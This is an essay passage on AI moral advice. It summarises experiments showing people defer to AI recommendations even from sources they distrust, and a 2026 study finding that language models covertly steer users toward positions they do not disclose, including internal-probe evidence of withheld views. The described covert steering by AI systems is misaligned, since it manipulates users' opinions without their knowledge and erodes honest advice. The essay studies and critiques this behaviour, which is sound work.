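*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the United Kingdom on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

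In the first experiment, 189 people read short pieces of advice that GPT-4o had written. Some saw the advice attributed to ChatGPT and others to a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the attribution made no significant difference to their answers.

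In the second experiment, 490 participants first talked to a system called AdviceAI, which Landes and colleagues had set up to give half of them useless advice. It recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to one person who asked about lazy teammates. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma they had already answered. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points. Participants who had received the useless advice rated the system as far less trustworthy, but there was no detectable difference in how far the two groups followed its later advice.

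In the third experiment, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave them either good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The absurd reasons included a warning that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price. People who got no reasons, only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, became 6.9 points more selfish. Good reasons weren't significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Absurd reasons made people 6.9 points less selfish.

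Landes and colleagues are worried by their conclusion that people defer to the recommendation as long as it seems good enough. The third experiment should worry a conciliationist less, because a reliable adviser's bare verdict is evidence, and the conciliatory rule requires moving a few points in response. The second experiment is more troubling, because an adviser that has just recommended interpretive dance deserves much less weight than one that has been sensible throughout.

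One innocent explanation for these results is that the four sentences of argument may have told participants nothing new, since everyone already knows the reasons for keeping a promise and for wanting another $100. The arguments about animal minds are less familiar and might have more influence. The studies also measured opinions immediately after the advice, so they don't show whether the changes lasted.

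Still, they cast doubt on an attractive compromise, in which the assistant gives its verdict on eating meat along with its reasons and lets the user judge them for herself. She may simply adopt the verdict. If the assistant gives her the arguments on both sides without a verdict, she has no recommendation to defer to.

An AI that sets out to persuade can have a lasting effect. Landes and colleagues cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, a drop that had not changed significantly two months later. This result doesn't establish how much such systems sway people in ordinary moral conversation, because conspiracy theories conflict with known facts in a way that views on meat don't, and an assistant that gives its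 opinion when asked isn't trying to persuade. But even a weak effect becomes large across many conversations. If a million users asked about meat and the answer changed the minds of 2 percent, 20,000 people would have moved in the same direction because of how one company trained its model.

An assistant's influence on moral opinion would be a good thing if the assistant were right, so an objection to that influence needs a further premise. One is that the assistant may well be wrong, which depends on the same evidence as the first three steps. The other is that a company shouldn't have so much power over moral opinion even when the assistant is right. This second premise doesn't depend on conciliationism, and it applies more widely than the argument about assistants. It would also count against giving verdicts on abortion, where most philosophers agree.

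### Advice that reveals a withheld view

An assistant can influence users without stating a verdict. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions. Fifty were moral dilemmas, and the others concerned public policy, social conventions, software and how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side. They then had a user ask for help thinking the question through in new conversations, once leaning towards the model's side and once leaning against it.

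Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers arranged the scores so that a positive number always favours the side the model had chosen. If *a* is the score when the user leans towards that side and *b* is the score when she leans against it, then

model's influence = (*a* + *b*) / 2

user's influence = (*a* − *b*) / 2

If a model argues for its own side no matter who asks, both scores are 4, so its influence is 4 and the user's is 0. If it agrees with every user, the scores are 4 and −4, so its influence is 0 and the user's is 4. The table gives the averages for public policy.

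| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok told users that governments shouldn't cancel student debt, whichever way the users leaned. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen and Ministral mostly supported what the user already thought. Sonnet and Muse usually gave no verdict. Every model could set aside its own position when a user asked it to argue for a particular view, so the differences aren't due to ability. Pradhan and colleagues attribute them to training, whether or not the developers intended them.

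All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions. This may be partly justified, because some of the moral questions have fairly obvious answers. One is whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information after secretly gaining access to it, and a good adviser should discourage that whatever the user thinks. A similar push on eating meat would be harder to defend.

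Users usually couldn't tell that a model had a side. When somebody else had put the question to the user, 46 percent of replies one-sidedly criticized her position if the model had chosen the other side, compared with 16 percent if it had chosen the same side. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model didn't present any view as its own. Sonnet stated its view most often, in 42 percent of its critical replies.

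The line between open and hidden steering isn't always clear. When asked whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay, Sonnet offered to test both users' views and nudged both towards "acceptable", with scores of 2.0 and 1.5. Pradhan and colleagues cite this as covert steering, although one of the replies included a "tentative take".

A model that withholds a verdict has not necessarily suspended judgment. Sonnet and Muse withheld verdicts on policy questions almost equally often, but when the researchers made them choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of those questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent. Sonnet may therefore have been undecided, while Muse seems to have had views it did not state.

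An undecided juror can write a firm opinion if the judge insists on one, so a forced choice doesn't prove belief. The researchers found further evidence inside the three models whose weights are public. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a user's lean matched the side the model had chosen. On policy questions it was right 88 percent of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53 percent, even though Ministral's advice followed users closely. When the researchers pushed that internal activity in the opposite direction, the advice of two of the three models reversed. So these models represent which side they would choose, and in some conversations that affects what they tell the user. This doesn't prove that they believe anything, and the researchers couldn't run these tests on Sonnet, Grok or GPT-5.6 Terra.

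Pradhan and colleagues recommend that models disclose when their own position is shaping their advice. Askell and Carlsmith suggest a similar test for manipulation, asking whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it is trying to influence them. Disclosure would be more honest, but it might not protect users much. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people followed advice just as readily from sources they rated as less trustworthy.

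An assistant told to withhold its verdict on eating meat could do so and still favour one side, by questioning meat-eaters' reasons more sharply than vegetarians'. Its developers can check for this without knowing whether it has beliefs. They can have two users ask it for help, one leaning towards giving up meat and the other towards continuing to eat it. They can then repeat the requests in many wordings, score each reply by which side it favours, and average the scores. If the average is well to one side, the assistant is steering both users the same way, even if it tells each that the question is open.
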